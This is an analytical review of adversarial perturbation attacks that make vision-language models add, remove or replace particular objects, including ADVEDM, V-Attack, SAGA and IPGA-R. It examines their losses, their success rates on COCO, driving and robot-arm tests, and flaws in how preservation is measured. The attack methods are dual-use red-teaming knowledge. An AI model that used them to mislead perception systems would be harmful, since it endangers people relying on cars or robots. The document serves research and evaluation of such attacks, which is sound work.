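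Let $c'$ be the attacked image's [CLS] vector and $t$ the text embedding of the object's name. For patch $i$, let $p_i$, $p'_i$ and $m_i$ be its features in the clean image, the attacked image and the blacked-out copy, and let $a_i$ and $a'_i$ be its attention weights before and after the attack. The three losses are

$$L_{\text{cls}} = \cos(c', t)$$

$$L_{p} = -\cos(p'_i, m_i) \quad \text{for marked patches}$$

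$$L_{\text{fix}} = -\cos(a'_i p'_i,\; a_i p_i) \quad \text{for all other patches}$$

The attack minimises a weighted sum of the three terms, with weights of 0.5, 2 and 0.2. Lowering the first makes the summary of the whole image a worse match for "truck". Lowering the second pulls the marked patches toward their blacked-out versions. The third, the fixing term, keeps the remaining patches close to their clean values.

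The attention weights in the fixing term are meant to protect the most important patches most closely. But cosine similarity ignores vector length, so if each patch has a single weight, as the paper's description suggests, the weights cancel and the term only preserves the direction of each patch feature. The weights would matter if $a$ stood for the full table of attention between patches, but then each product would also contain information from the marked patches.

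Always marking 20% of the patches is crude too. In the COCO photographs used in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026), the chosen object covered 8% of LLaVA's patches on average, or about 46 of 576. For an object of that size, at least 69 of the 115 marked patches show something else. The attack is also meant to blank those, and the fixing term doesn't protect them.

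### Adding an object

To add a pedestrian to an empty crossing, the attacker first picks a square of background by hand, 100 × 100 pixels in the experiments. The attacker then generates a reference picture that shows only a pedestrian and uses its features as the target. A word would be a poor target because CLIP's text and image vectors occupy different parts of the embedding space.

The patch features in the square move toward those of the reference picture, while the fixing term holds the other patches in place. The [CLS] vector moves toward an equal blend of the clean image's vector and the reference picture's. This blend avoids much of the damage that a target such as "red" alone would cause. If the two vectors were at right angles and equally long, the blend would still have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the clean image's vector.

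Encoders give little attention to plain background, so they might miss an object placed there. The attack therefore sets new target weights, using 0.4 times the reference picture's attention inside the square and 0.6 times the clean image's attention elsewhere. These factors also cancel in a cosine calculated patch by patch, so the published formulas don't explain how this step would draw more attention to the square, although the code may do something different.

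### How much of the scene survives

*ADVEDM* reports results on 1,000 COCO images with a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the semantic preservation rate (SPR), both in percent.

| Victim | Removing an object | Adding an object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 75.2 / 71.3 | 68.4 / 75.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 73.9 / 66.4 | 67.1 / 72.6 |
| Otter | 80.9 / 64.4 | 72.8 / 69.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 74.3 / 65.3 | 69.5 / 68.2 |
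| OpenFlamingo | 79.6 / 66.2 | 73.3 / 72.9 |
| Average | 76.8 / 66.7 | 70.2 / 71.6 |

The removal attack is selective. The target disappeared in 76.8% of cases, while a third of the described objects disappeared. The global attacks on the same test removed the target about as often as they removed everything else.

Losing a third of the objects is still a lot of damage for an attack that should change one. A count like the earlier one for IPGA-R helps explain why. In an encoder with 576 patches and 1,024 numbers per patch, the fixing term covers 461 × 1,024 = 472,064 numbers, more than the 338,688 pixel values of a 336 × 336 image. The attacker generally can't hold them all exactly and still change the image, whereas IPGA-R has only 22,272 numbers to hold. (Many of the encoder's numbers vary together, so approximate preservation is easier than the raw count suggests.)

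In a smaller test on 100 images, SPR falls to about 35% for removal and 40% for addition without the fixing term. The success rate drops sharply if either of the other two losses is left out. The global attacks kept only 11% to 19% of objects in the main test, so targeting particular patches seems to preserve some of the scene by itself. The fixing term adds roughly another 30 points. This split is approximate because the two tests used different numbers of images.

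The fixing term is a penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that the rest stays the same. At 4/255 the noise was too weak to change the description reliably. SPR fell at budgets of 12/255 and above, probably because a larger budget lets the more heavily weighted losses do more damage. So 8/255 is a compromise for this attack. A version that used several surrogates against commercial models at 16/255 still kept about 70% of objects when removing one.

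### Wrong decisions that look valid

For a car or a robot, success also depends on whether the false description leads to a usable plan. Conventional attacks averaged 14% to 20% success on the two sets of 100 road scenes. On the same sets, removal succeeded in 74.5% and 80.8% of cases, and addition in 71.5% and 76.3%.

Dolphins, a VLM built for driving, was the easiest of the four victim models to mislead, with success rates of 84% and 86% for removal. With 100 scenes, a success rate of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. But there is no sign that specialising in driving protected Dolphins.

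For its robot test, *ADVEDM* used 100 photographs of objects on a desk and also ran the models on a real robot arm. Removal succeeded in 68.8% of cases and addition in 64.5%. In one task, involving a CD and a toy person, the model aborted after a conventional attack. The removal attack hid only the triangle, and the model planned to remove the CD and then wait for further instructions. After the addition attack, the model detected a cup that wasn't there and planned to put the toy person in it.

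Both answers count as successes, although the first is a fairly safe error. The risks are reversed in the driving example, where removing the truck makes the car accelerate and adding a pedestrian makes it brake unnecessarily. A single success rate therefore counts dangerous errors and nuisances together.

These tests also provide less evidence of preservation than the COCO test. The models' plans don't list everything in view, so *ADVEDM* reports no SPR for them. A valid plan shows that the model still recognised the kind of scene and the objects the plan needed, but its recognition of other objects could have changed without affecting the plan.

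### Hiding a boxed region

Two related attacks help show whether explicit protection is worth having. Both hide whatever is inside a box the user draws, for instance to keep a private detail from a VLM. The papers present them as privacy tools, but the mechanism is the same.

*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) reduces the attention that the encoder's early layers give to patches in the box and shrinks those patches' value vectors. Its loss has no term for preserving the rest of the image. The noise also has no limit in the main experiments, so the reported drop of up to 98% in detections isn't directly comparable with results from attacks limited to 8/255.

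Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, argue that suppressing a region leaves a gap that the language model fills with invented objects. They instead make the boxed patches resemble the background. One loss matches the mean and spread of the boxed and background features, and another pulls each boxed feature toward a weighted average of background features. A third penalises changes outside the box, much like the fixing term in *ADVEDM*.

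They compared their attack with VIP on COCO photographs and three victim models. VIP hid the object in 80% to 88% of cases and kept 42% to 48% of the objects named in the clean description. Their attack hid it in 89% to 95% of cases and kept 77% to 82%, but it needs full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 51 levels out of 255, more than six times the budget in *ADVEDM*.

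The reported hallucination rate adds little independent evidence about invented objects. In 23 of the 24 attack results, it is exactly one minus the share of objects preserved, although the definitions of the two measures don't require that.

Still, the preservation results agree with the ablation in *ADVEDM*. Two attacks that target a region without protecting the rest keep 35% to 48% of the described objects, while two with a penalty on other patches keep 67% to 82%. The attacks use different budgets and count objects differently, but choosing the right patches is clearly not enough to preserve the rest of the image.

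Guesmi and Shafique also tested BLIP-2, where they attacked the encoder and ignored the Q-Former because its outputs "discard spatial correspondence". Cao and colleagues chose the Q-Former because they considered it the more precise place to act. In the COCO test on BLIP-2, the encoder-level attack hid 92% of the targeted objects and kept 79% of the others, so its effect evidently passes through the Q-Former.

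### How mixed are patch features?

Nie and colleagues propose attacking the encoder's value features instead of its patch features. Self-attention mixes information from the rest of the scene into each patch feature, which they think makes patch features the wrong target.

Value features are the value vectors of the encoder's last attention layer, taken before that layer mixes them across patches. But in CLIP ViT-L/14, the 24-layer encoder that Nie and colleagues analysed, the first 23 layers have already exchanged information between patches. The learned matrix that produces the value features can make local information easier to read by shrinking other parts of the vector, although it can't restore local detail that earlier layers have lost.

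Nie and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that a few channels (individual numbers in a feature vector) are much larger than the rest in the final patch features. The same channels are large in the [CLS] vector, while in value features the channels are closer in size. Since [CLS] summarises the image, they infer that the large channels contain whole-scene information and that value features suppress it.

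*Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes a mechanism that fits this account. A few "global patches" receive high attention from every other patch. Because each patch's attention weights add up to 1, less is left for neighbouring patches or for patches that show the same object.

The second piece of evidence is entropy, which measures how evenly the numbers in a feature map are spread:

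$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $N$ is the number of entries in the map, and a softmax turns the entries into the shares $p_k$. The entropy of patch features drops sharply in the middle layers, while that of value features stays high. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that value features retain richer local information, but high entropy only shows that the map isn't dominated by a few entries, which the channel analysis had already suggested. A map with identical entries would score 1, the maximum, and contain no information about the image.

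The third test compares the features with text, which is closer to what an attacker needs. In one example, the best-matching value feature had a similarity of 0.28 with "dog", against 0.22 for the best patch feature. For "horse", the figures were 0.33 and 0.25. The value features also gave clearer maps of where the animals were.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison across the COCO validation set in *TraceCLIP*. For each object, they checked whether the patch that best matched its name lay inside the object's box, and whether the average of the features inside the box matched the right category name best. These are the results for ViT-L/14.

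| Features compared with the object's name | Best patch is in the box | Box gets the right category |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch features | 14.0% | 8.7% |
| Last-layer value features | 26.4% | 7.4% |
| Contributions to [CLS] | 68.9% | 47.1% |

Value features find the object nearly twice as often as patch features do, but they are no better at identifying it. On a smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, the advantage in finding objects almost disappears (21.8% compared with 19.9%). This matters because Nie and colleagues use a ViT-B/16 as one of the surrogates in their main experiments, but they process the value features further, so the table doesn't test their attack's exact input.

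The last row of the table suggests that CLIP contains good local information. A patch's contribution to [CLS] is its value vector weighted by the attention [CLS] gives it in each attention head, then converted into the space CLIP shares with text. Liu and colleagues traced the loss of readability to the point where the last layer adds its attention output to the patch vectors it received. On ViT-L/14, the share of boxes with the right category fell from 37.9% just before that addition to 9.9% just after.

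These results also raise a question about how *ADVEDM*'s removal attack selects patches. On average, final patch features inside an object's box matched the object's name slightly less well than those outside. If the same holds for the encoders under attack, the 20% of patches that best match the name will often miss much of the object. That could explain some of the lost content, although the attack succeeds often enough that the selection can't be useless.

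### What the language model can read

A patch feature may contain local information even if it matches a word's CLIP text vector poorly. A VLM's projector and language model are trained to use patch features without comparing them with those text vectors.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the visual vectors that enter the language model with an average vector. They chose objects that the models couldn't guess from the background. LLaVA-7B named the target object in 58.1% of cases with all vectors intact. Replacing the vectors at the object's position, 8% of the total, lowered this to 19.4%, while replacing a random 8% lowered it only to 56.6%. For InternVL3.5, replacing the object's vectors lowered the rate from 83.3% to 33.2%, and random replacement hardly affected it.

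So most of the information LLaVA uses to name an object comes from the object's own patches. Some of it spreads to nearby patches, since replacing a ring of neighbouring vectors as well brought LLaVA down to 11.3%. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), an earlier replacement study, also concluded that information about an object stays near its position.

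Schaumlöffel and colleagues then replaced the vectors whose norms were unusually large, about 1% of the total. Nie and colleagues associate such vectors with whole-scene information. LLaVA's score rose slightly, to 59.5%, so it didn't need these vectors to name objects.

These findings are consistent if patch features are mostly local but hard to interpret by matching them with words. CLIP showed a similar pattern with colours, where a trained probe could identify each object's colour but a comparison with captions could not. *ADVEDM* uses text to choose patches but changes them by matching image features with other image features. It therefore depends much less on how well its features match words than an attack that uses text for both steps.

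### Moving value features from one word to another

V-Attack, which Nie and colleagues built on this analysis, does use text for both steps. The attacker supplies a source word such as "dog" and a target word such as "cat". An extra attention step first lets patches with similar value features reinforce each other. This brings back some mixing, but mainly between similar patches.

Let $s_i(\text{dog})$ be the similarity between the resulting feature of patch $i$ and the word "dog". The attack selects every patch above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarity in the image:

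$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_i s_i(\text{dog}) + \min_i s_i(\text{dog})\big)$$

It then maximises, over the selected patches and all surrogate encoders,

$$\sum_{i:\, s_i(\text{dog}) > \tau} \big[\, s_i(\text{cat}) - s_i(\text{dog}) \,\big].$$

If the similarities range from 0.04 to 0.28, the threshold is 0.16. A selected patch with 0.28 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat" adds −0.08 to the sum. If the noise changes those figures to 0.10 and 0.30, the patch adds 0.20.

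Unlike the fixed 20% in *ADVEDM*, this rule can select few patches for a small dog and many for a large one. But the attack recalculates the threshold at every step. If the noise has lowered the best match to 0.12 and the worst is still 0.04, the threshold is now their midpoint, 0.08, and a patch of carpet with a similarity of 0.09 becomes a target. Some patch always lies above the midpoint unless all the similarities are equal, so the attack can keep making patches more cat-like after none of them resembles a dog any more, and no other term opposes this.

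### What V-Attack's scores show

Nie and colleagues tested 300 COCO images with a budget of 16/255. They scored each answer 1 if it named only the target object, 0 if it named only the original, and 0.5 otherwise. V-Attack averaged 0.567 on captions and 0.560 on questions about the object, while M-Attack, the best earlier method, averaged 0.450 and 0.411. These averages are not success rates because they include partial credit.

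The averages cover three open models and GPT-4o. On the open models alone, V-Attack scored 0.533 on captions and 0.548 on questions, and M-Attack scored 0.419 and 0.390.

The paper's headline average improvement of 36% is relative. It matches the question task, where the scores are 0.560 and 0.411, an absolute gain of 0.149. For captions, the relative gain is 26%. M-Attack was designed to match a whole target picture, so its lower score on replacing one object is weak evidence about value features.

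A better comparison is X-Attack, which is identical to V-Attack except that it selects and changes patch features instead of value features. V-Attack scored higher on every model and both tasks. This is good evidence that value features help an attack of this kind, but it doesn't show why, because X-Attack uses patch features both to find the object and to alter it.

Other results suggest that the advantage of value features lies in locating the object. Without patch selection, V-Attack's score on questions to DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463. Liu and colleagues found that value features were better for locating objects but not for naming them. An attack that located the object with value features and then changed its patch features would show whether value features also have an advantage in making the change.

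Nie and colleagues also used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to compare V-Attack with a version that targets all patch features. At 16/255, V-Attack scored 0.471 on LLaVA, 0.424 on InternVL and 0.421 on DeepSeek-VL, while the all-patch version scored 0.388, 0.325 and 0.349. Part of the difference must come from selecting patches at all.

Because the scores cover only the target object, selected examples are the only evidence that the rest of the picture is preserved. Some look good, such as a caption with an apple beside a black telephone on a desk. Others are doubtful, such as a picture with an elephant where the target was a rhinoceros. One of the questions about that picture mentioned a group near water, but the caption after the attack described a toy dinosaur and a toy rhinoceros, and it got full marks.

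V-Attack's perturbation budget is another reason to doubt that it preserves the rest of the scene. In the ablation, *ADVEDM* lost much of its ability to do so at 12/255 and above, even with a fixing term. V-Attack uses 16/255 without such a term. Its method of choosing patches may compensate, but showing that would require a count of the objects or answers that survive the attack.

### Why confining the noise doesn't help much

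*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGA, an attack that chooses where to put the noise but not which features to change. It takes an attention map from an open VLM and first adds noise to the regions that get the most attention. Over ten stages, it widens the set of candidate regions to cover the whole image.

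SAGA is designed to make the whole picture match a new caption and has no loss term for preserving anything. On 100 ordinary questions about images, it reduced the average accuracy of four models from 71% to 44%. Kwak and colleagues reasonably count this drop as a success, but a fine-grained attack should avoid such damage to the rest of the image.

Even for SAGA's own purpose, the choice of region matters little. On Qwen3.8 27B, the attack succeeded in 47% of cases with high-attention regions, 45% with random regions and 43% with low-attention regions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 49%, 47.2% and 46.2%. With 1,000 images, each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The order of the regions made a larger difference. SAGA's total noise was about 15% smaller than M-Attack's.

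Kwak and colleagues also measured how noise in one region affects attention elsewhere. If a region loses attention, other regions must gain it. Suppose the attacked region starts with a share $m$ of the attention and loses $\Delta$ of it. If the noise has no direct effect on other regions, each of them grows by the same proportion:

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-m}$$

In a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, attacking the tenth of the patches with the most attention cut their share of the total from about 39% to 20%. The formula predicts that attention to every other region will grow by about 32%, but it grew by 43% for the next tenth and by 28% for the rest. The formula is therefore approximate, though it shows how noise confined to one object changes a model's attention to everything else.

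### A projector is optional, but protection isn't

The attacks differ most in what they try to keep unchanged.

| Attack | How it chooses what to change | What its loss protects |
|---|---|---|
| IPGA-R | Query outputs that best match the target text | The other 29 query outputs |
| *ADVEDM* | Patches that match the object's name, or a square of background | All other patch features |
| Guesmi and Shafique | Patches in a box | Patch features outside the box |
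| VIP | Patches in a box | Nothing |
| V-Attack | Value features that match the source word | Nothing |
| SAGA | Regions with high attention | Nothing |

Fine-grained control over which objects a model reports doesn't require a query-based projector. *ADVEDM* achieves it on LLaVA, which has no Q-Former, and does about as well on BLIP-2, which has one. Guesmi and Shafique also achieve it with a different loss, though under easier conditions for the attacker. Like IPGA-R, both attacks explicitly penalize changing the rest. The ablation in *ADVEDM* suggests that this penalty matters more than whether the attack works on queries or patches.

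We can't fairly compare the precision of the two approaches, because Cao and colleagues measured preservation with single questions, while *ADVEDM* used lists of objects. The two tests also used different images and targets.

The Q-Former may still have an advantage for attributes. IPGA-R can make a model answer that a wooden crate is metal, whereas the encoder-level attacks add, hide or replace whole objects. Blacking out the patches of a brown house gives the attacker no target for a red one, and a box around the house doesn't separate its colour from its shape. An edited picture could supply that target. Jang and colleagues used one to turn an apple into a baseball, but that also replaced a whole object. A test that changed only the colour through patch features, with the same questions and victim models as IPGA-R, would show whether the projector adds anything for attributes.

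## How is it checked that the rest of the image is unchanged?

The result depends heavily on how preservation is checked. The older global attacks look far less destructive when Cao and colleagues ask one unrelated question per image than when *ADVEDM* compares whole descriptions. The two tests also used different targets, which may explain part of the difference. A preservation score is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures and what it would have been without an attack.

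### Changes to pixels and changes to meaning

The perturbation budget limits the largest change to any pixel value. Some papers also report the average size of the change (based on the L1 norm) and its root mean square (based on the L2 norm). If noise moves half the pixel values by 8 and leaves the rest alone, the largest change is 8, the average is 4 and the root mean square is about 5.7. Perceptual distances compare the features a trained network extracts from the original and altered images, and they usually match human judgements better than a norm does.

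All of these measures compare one image with another without using the victim model. They help estimate whether a person would notice the noise, but they don't show what the model still identifies correctly.

Nie and colleagues report that V-Attack changes pixel values by 0.074 on average and MF-ii by only 0.032. But MF-ii is also the attack that left just 11% of described objects in *ADVEDM*. (The scale of these norms is unclear. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 16/255 allows an average change of at most 0.063, so V-Attack's figure would be impossible.)

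The size of the perturbation budget is an equally poor guide to how much an attack harms a model's answers. In *QAVA*, Zhang and colleagues tested InstructBLIP on questions about attacked photographs. Its score fell from 78.0 on clean images to 48.9 with the smallest budget, 4/255. Quadrupling the budget to 16/255 lowered the score only to 38.9.

The same budget can also have very different effects on different inputs. With a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* completely replaced the main subject in 35.9% of videos but in almost no still images.

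### What one unrelated question can show

CleanACC measures meaning directly. For image $i$, let $u_i$ be the unrelated question, $c_i$ its accepted answer and $M(x'_i, u_i)$ the model's answer about the attacked image. Then

$$\text{CleanACC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[M(x'_i, u_i) = c_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. If a model answers the unrelated question correctly for three of four attacked images, CleanACC is 75%.

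Averaged over many images, this gives a reasonable estimate of how often an attack spoils the kind of fact the questions cover, but it shows very little about any single image. Suppose a picture contains 20 facts someone might ask about, and the attack has spoiled three. One random question would miss all the damage 85% of the time, while five different random questions would miss it only 40% of the time.

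Cao and colleagues chose unrelated questions about regions that don't overlap with the target. This keeps them separate from the question about the target, but leaves out the facts most at risk. If the attack recolours a house, the number of windows and the snow on the roof are probably easier to disturb than something on the other side of the picture.

Yes/no questions are easier to score well on, because a model that has lost the relevant information can still guess. The scores below, from *QAVA*'s attack on InstructBLIP's query outputs, show how much the type of question matters. They come from VQA v2, a set of questions about everyday photographs with ten human answers to each.

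| Type of question | Clean images | Attacked images | Share of the score that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78% |
| Number | 69.7 | 43.3 | 62% |
| Other | 67.0 | 22.1 | 33% |

The images and the noise are the same in every row. The attack appears to preserve more than three quarters of what the model knew when measured with yes/no questions alone, but a third when measured with open questions alone. If guessing scores 50 on yes/no questions, the attack removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing on those questions.

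Cao and colleagues used yes/no questions as well as questions about the properties, positions and existence of objects, but they don't report CleanACC separately for each type, so we can't tell how much of IPGA-R's CleanACC of 74% to 86% depends on questions a model could get right by guessing.

### How much preservation comes free?

An attack can leave many answers unchanged even without a term that protects them. In one example from *QAVA*, a conventional attack with no such term aims to spoil the answer to "Did she get married?" about a picture of a little girl. Afterwards, the model still correctly reports one frisbee, a blue hat, a dress, shoes and no hydrants, because the attack wasn't optimized to change those answers.

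To check whether other answers changed, Zhang and colleagues attacked InstructBLIP's answer to a single question, then asked it 50 questions about each image. Its score fell from 78.0 to 57.1, or 73% of the original. When the attack used a random question unrelated to the picture, the score fell to 62.8, or 81% of the original.

These results are useful reference points for IPGA-R, though not a fair comparison. The attack in *QAVA* only had to cause a wrong answer, whereas IPGA-R has to cause a particular one. InstructBLIP also got some of the 50 questions wrong before the attack, while CleanACC covers only questions that the model originally answered correctly. But the results show that preserving about three quarters of the answers isn't impressive by itself.

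How well an attack preserves the rest of the image without explicit protection depends on its loss. The attack on InstructBLIP's query outputs, which also used one random question, left only 59% of the clean score. An attack on query outputs may therefore need explicit protection just to preserve as much as an ordinary attack on one answer does.

The natural baseline is the same attack without its protective term, tested on the same questions. For IPGA-R, that baseline is plain IPGA, so the protective term accounts for only the few points of CleanACC that IPGA-R gains over IPGA.

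### Comparing lists of objects

The semantic preservation rate (SPR) covers much more of the picture than one question does. With $D$ for the objects named in the clean description and $D'$ for those named after the attack, it is

$$\text{SPR} = \frac{|D' \cap D|}{|D|}$$

Suppose the description of the clean image includes a house, a boy, a snowsuit, a sled and a fence. After the attack, the description includes a house, a boy, a snowsuit, a fence, a dog and a tractor. Four of the five original objects remain, so SPR is 80%, and the invented dog and tractor don't lower it. Dividing by the seven distinct objects in the two descriptions would count those additions as errors too, giving 4/7, or 57%.

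SPR also doesn't measure attributes or relations, so for an attack on colour or material it would miss both the intended change and many side effects. If the attack turns the brown house red, "house" stays on both lists. If it also accidentally turns the snowsuit green and puts the boy behind the fence, SPR is still 100%. This matters less for *ADVEDM*, which only tries to add or remove objects and leaves positions and relations to later work.

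Another problem is that *ADVEDM* describes SPR as measuring the retention of *other* objects, but the formula includes every object in the clean description, even the target. If the attack removes the sled and changes nothing else, the formula gives 80% instead of 100%.

The size of this effect depends on how many objects are named in a description. With ten objects, a removal attack that succeeds in 76.8% of cases would lose about 7.7 points of SPR from its successful removals alone. That could explain why the removal attack scored 4.9 points below the addition attack, which doesn't need to remove anything. If the code excludes the target, the gap must have another cause.

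SPR also needs a baseline from clean images, which *ADVEDM* doesn't report. VLMs often generate text with some randomness, so two descriptions of the same photograph may mention different objects. If two clean descriptions shared 85% of their objects on average, an attack with an SPR of 67% would have lowered the score by about 18 points, rather than the 33 implied by a baseline of 100%.

Repeating the same request doesn't always show how much a description would change without an attack. Some evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, so a second run gives an identical description. But even a trivial change to the pixels could change the wording. Adding random noise with the same budget as the attack shows how much of the change would happen anyway.

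A low SPR is also hard to interpret, because descriptions of two unrelated photographs may both mention a person or a table. SPR can therefore stay above zero even when nothing specific to the original image is preserved. Comparing descriptions of randomly paired images would show what SPR to expect by chance. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the 11% left by MF-ii reflects preservation or coincidence.

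### Comparing whole descriptions

*ADVEDM* also reports semantic similarity, which avoids lists. A text encoder $E_t$ turns the clean description $T$ and the attacked one $T'$ into vectors, and the score is the cosine between them:

$$\text{SS} = \cos\big(E_t(T), E_t(T')\big)$$

This can in principle register a changed colour or an invented dog. The trouble is that it also penalises the change the attacker wanted.

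The earlier example with four axes shows the problem if the axes now represent facts in a text. The clean description contains "brown" and two other facts, so its vector is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(0,1,1,1)$. A perfect attack changes only the colour and gives $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(1,0,1,1)$, with a similarity of 0.67. A failed attack that leaves the house brown but loses one of the other facts gives $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,1,1,0)$ and scores better than the perfect attack, with a similarity of 0.82.

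Longer descriptions reduce this problem because a single changed word lowers the score less, but this also makes damage to other details harder to detect. A fairer reference would be a description of the clean image with only the target edited, so that a perfect attack would score 1.

In *ADVEDM*, similarity broadly agrees with SPR. Similarity is 0.29 for MF-ii and 0.68 and 0.73 for the two fine-grained attacks. The two measures can disagree when the differences between attacks are smaller. On LLaVA, MF-it preserved more objects than MF-ii (19.5% vs. 15.0%) but had a slightly lower similarity (0.34 vs. 0.36).

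A similarity of 0.29 also doesn't mean that 29% of the meaning was preserved. MF-ii preserved only 11% of the objects, and unrelated descriptions can have a positive similarity because they share common words and a similar style. Random pairs of clean descriptions would again show how much similarity to expect between unrelated descriptions.

For driving and robotics, *ADVEDM* reports no SPR, so similarity is the only measure of preservation. The fine-grained attacks scored about 0.50 to 0.53 on driving scenes and 0.45 on robot tasks, compared with about 0.25 and 0.12 for the older attacks. Part of this difference comes from format, because a wrong plan still contains an instruction to turn or go straight, whereas an error message does not resemble a normal plan. A dangerous plan can therefore be similar to the correct one on this measure even if several facts behind it have changed.

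### A score that rewards naming neither object

In V-Attack, Nie and colleagues score an answer 0 if it names only the original object and 1 if it names only the target. In their supplement, they give every other answer 0.5, including answers that name neither.

In an example meant to turn bananas into apples, an answer that names an apple scores 1, one that names several bananas scores 0, and one that identifies the long item in a bunch as a leaf scores 0.5. The average is 0.5, which seems fair.

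But an attack meant to turn an elephant into a rhinoceros also gets 0.5 on its three questions, and all three answers mention a dinosaur. In an attack meant to turn a teddy bear into a stuffed rabbit, the model's output places a bowl of pasta between the two plush figures, and that answer also gets 0.5.

This rule gives partial credit for the kind of damage a fine-grained attack should avoid. An attack that made every image so confusing that the model named neither object would score 0.5 on all of them. M-Attack, the best earlier method in the comparison, averaged less than that on both tasks.

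The average also leaves the actual success rate very uncertain. Let $s$ be the share of answers with a score of 1 and $h$ the share with 0.5. V-Attack's caption average means that

$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}h = 0.567, \qquad s + h \le 1.$$

$s$ would be 56.7% if every other answer scored 0, and 13.4% if no answer scored 0. Publishing the three shares would remove the uncertainty.

The appendix contains no score for the rest of the image either. All three questions per image are about the attacked object, and the rules for writing them say that they must address it from different perspectives without naming it. Green text in a few sample captions marks content that the attack didn't change, but Nie and colleagues don't count how often this happens.

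A comparison of four language models as judges gave average scores within about 0.03 of each other, so the choice of judge hardly affects the reported scores. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the scoring rule is close to a keyword search. All four judges could follow it perfectly and still give the bowl of pasta half a point.

### Why two good averages don't guarantee joint success

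A fine-grained attack succeeds on an image only if it changes the target and preserves the rest. Separate averages for the two conditions don't show how often both are met on the same image.

On BLIP-2, IPGA-R produced the false answer for 887 of 1,065 images and preserved the answer to the unrelated question for 907. It did both on between 729 images (68.5%) and 887 images (83.3%), depending on how much its 178 failures on the target overlap with its 158 failures on the unrelated question. The lower figure assumes no overlap, and the higher one assumes that all 158 failures on the unrelated question occurred on images where the target attack also failed.

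In general, with both rates written as fractions,

$$\max(0,\ \text{ASR} + \text{CleanACC} - 1)\ \le\ \text{joint success}\ \le\ \min(\text{ASR}, \text{CleanACC}).$$

The table applies this to the results of Cao and colleagues.

| Victim | Chain of Attack, joint success | IPGA-R, joint success |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 42.6% to 60.9% | 68.5% to 83.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.9% to 70.1% | 71.8% to 85.8% |
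| MiniGPT-4 | 30.5% to 64.7% | 41.0% to 66.9% |
| LLaVA | 25.8% to 61.2% | 42.2% to 65.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 25.5% to 51.5% | 35.8% to 52.4% |

On BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the worst case for IPGA-R is better than the best case for Chain of Attack, which is stronger evidence for IPGA-R than either average alone. On the other three models the ranges overlap, so the published figures aren't enough to tell which attack achieves both goals more often, although it is more likely to be IPGA-R.

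IPGA-R's joint success would be 71% on BLIP-2 and 44% on LLaVA-NeXT if the two outcomes were independent, but there is no good reason to assume independence. Noise strong enough to change the target may also be more likely to damage something else, which would push joint success toward the lower limit. But noise that makes the whole scene unrecognisable could make the attack fail on both the target and the rest of the image, which would push joint success toward the upper limit.

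Failed attacks can also make preservation look better than it is. On LLaVA-NeXT, IPGA-R missed its target in almost half of the images, and some of those images may have barely changed for the model. If all the errors on unrelated questions came from successful attacks, only 68% of those attacks would have preserved the unrelated answer, compared with the overall CleanACC of 83%.

The same reasoning applies to SPR. *ADVEDM*'s removal attack succeeded in 76.8% of cases and preserved 66.7% of objects on average. If the failed attacks preserved everything, the successful ones preserved only about 57% of objects.

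Preserving the answers to all unrelated questions gets harder as more are added. If each of five answers is preserved in 85% of images, all five are preserved in between 25% and 85% of images, or in 44% if the answers are independent. A CleanACC of 85% can therefore mean that most images lose at least one answer.

### When a description blends two scenes

The checks so far mark each answer right or wrong, apart from V-Attack's half points. Zhang and colleagues show in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* why this can be too simple. Their attack tries to replace a whole scene, and they test the result with four questions, each in a separate conversation so that one answer can't influence another. They ask the model to name the main object, describe the image in a sentence, say whether the new object is present, and say whether the old one is.

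At 4/255, the model confirmed the new object in 80.6% of image pairs, but fewer than half of these were complete replacements. The rest, 42.4% of all pairs, were partial replacements, in which the model confirmed the new object but didn't name it as the main one or didn't deny the old one. With only a single yes/no question about the new object, these would also have counted as successes.

With an adapted version of PA-Attack at 16/255, the model's answers denied that the old subject was present in 74.2% of videos but named the new one in only 3.9%. The absence of the old object from the answers is therefore weak evidence of a precise attack, because the model may now recognise very little.

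Even an attack meant to replace all the content can leave a mixture of old and new, as with the cat that lay on the dog's stone steps. In a video example, the attack was meant to turn a movie scene into one of someone peeling a potato. The model's description included a person peeling something with a knife, but also the woman, the outdoor setting and the watermark from the movie. When the model was asked for the main object or activity, its answer was "banana", which appeared in neither video.

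In another case, the model described a video of a cat as a video of someone making sauce. It still mentioned a red-capped bottle from the cat video, but called it olive oil and treated it as a likely ingredient. Checking only a list of objects could lead an evaluator to count the bottle as preserved, even though the model had given it a new role.

In a fine-grained attack, this kind of blending could spread the effect of a small change. A model that misreads one object may reinterpret the objects around it to fit. Some of these further changes are legitimate, since a real change to the object would also change some answers. To separate them from side effects of the attack, we need to know how the model would describe a picture in which the target had really changed.

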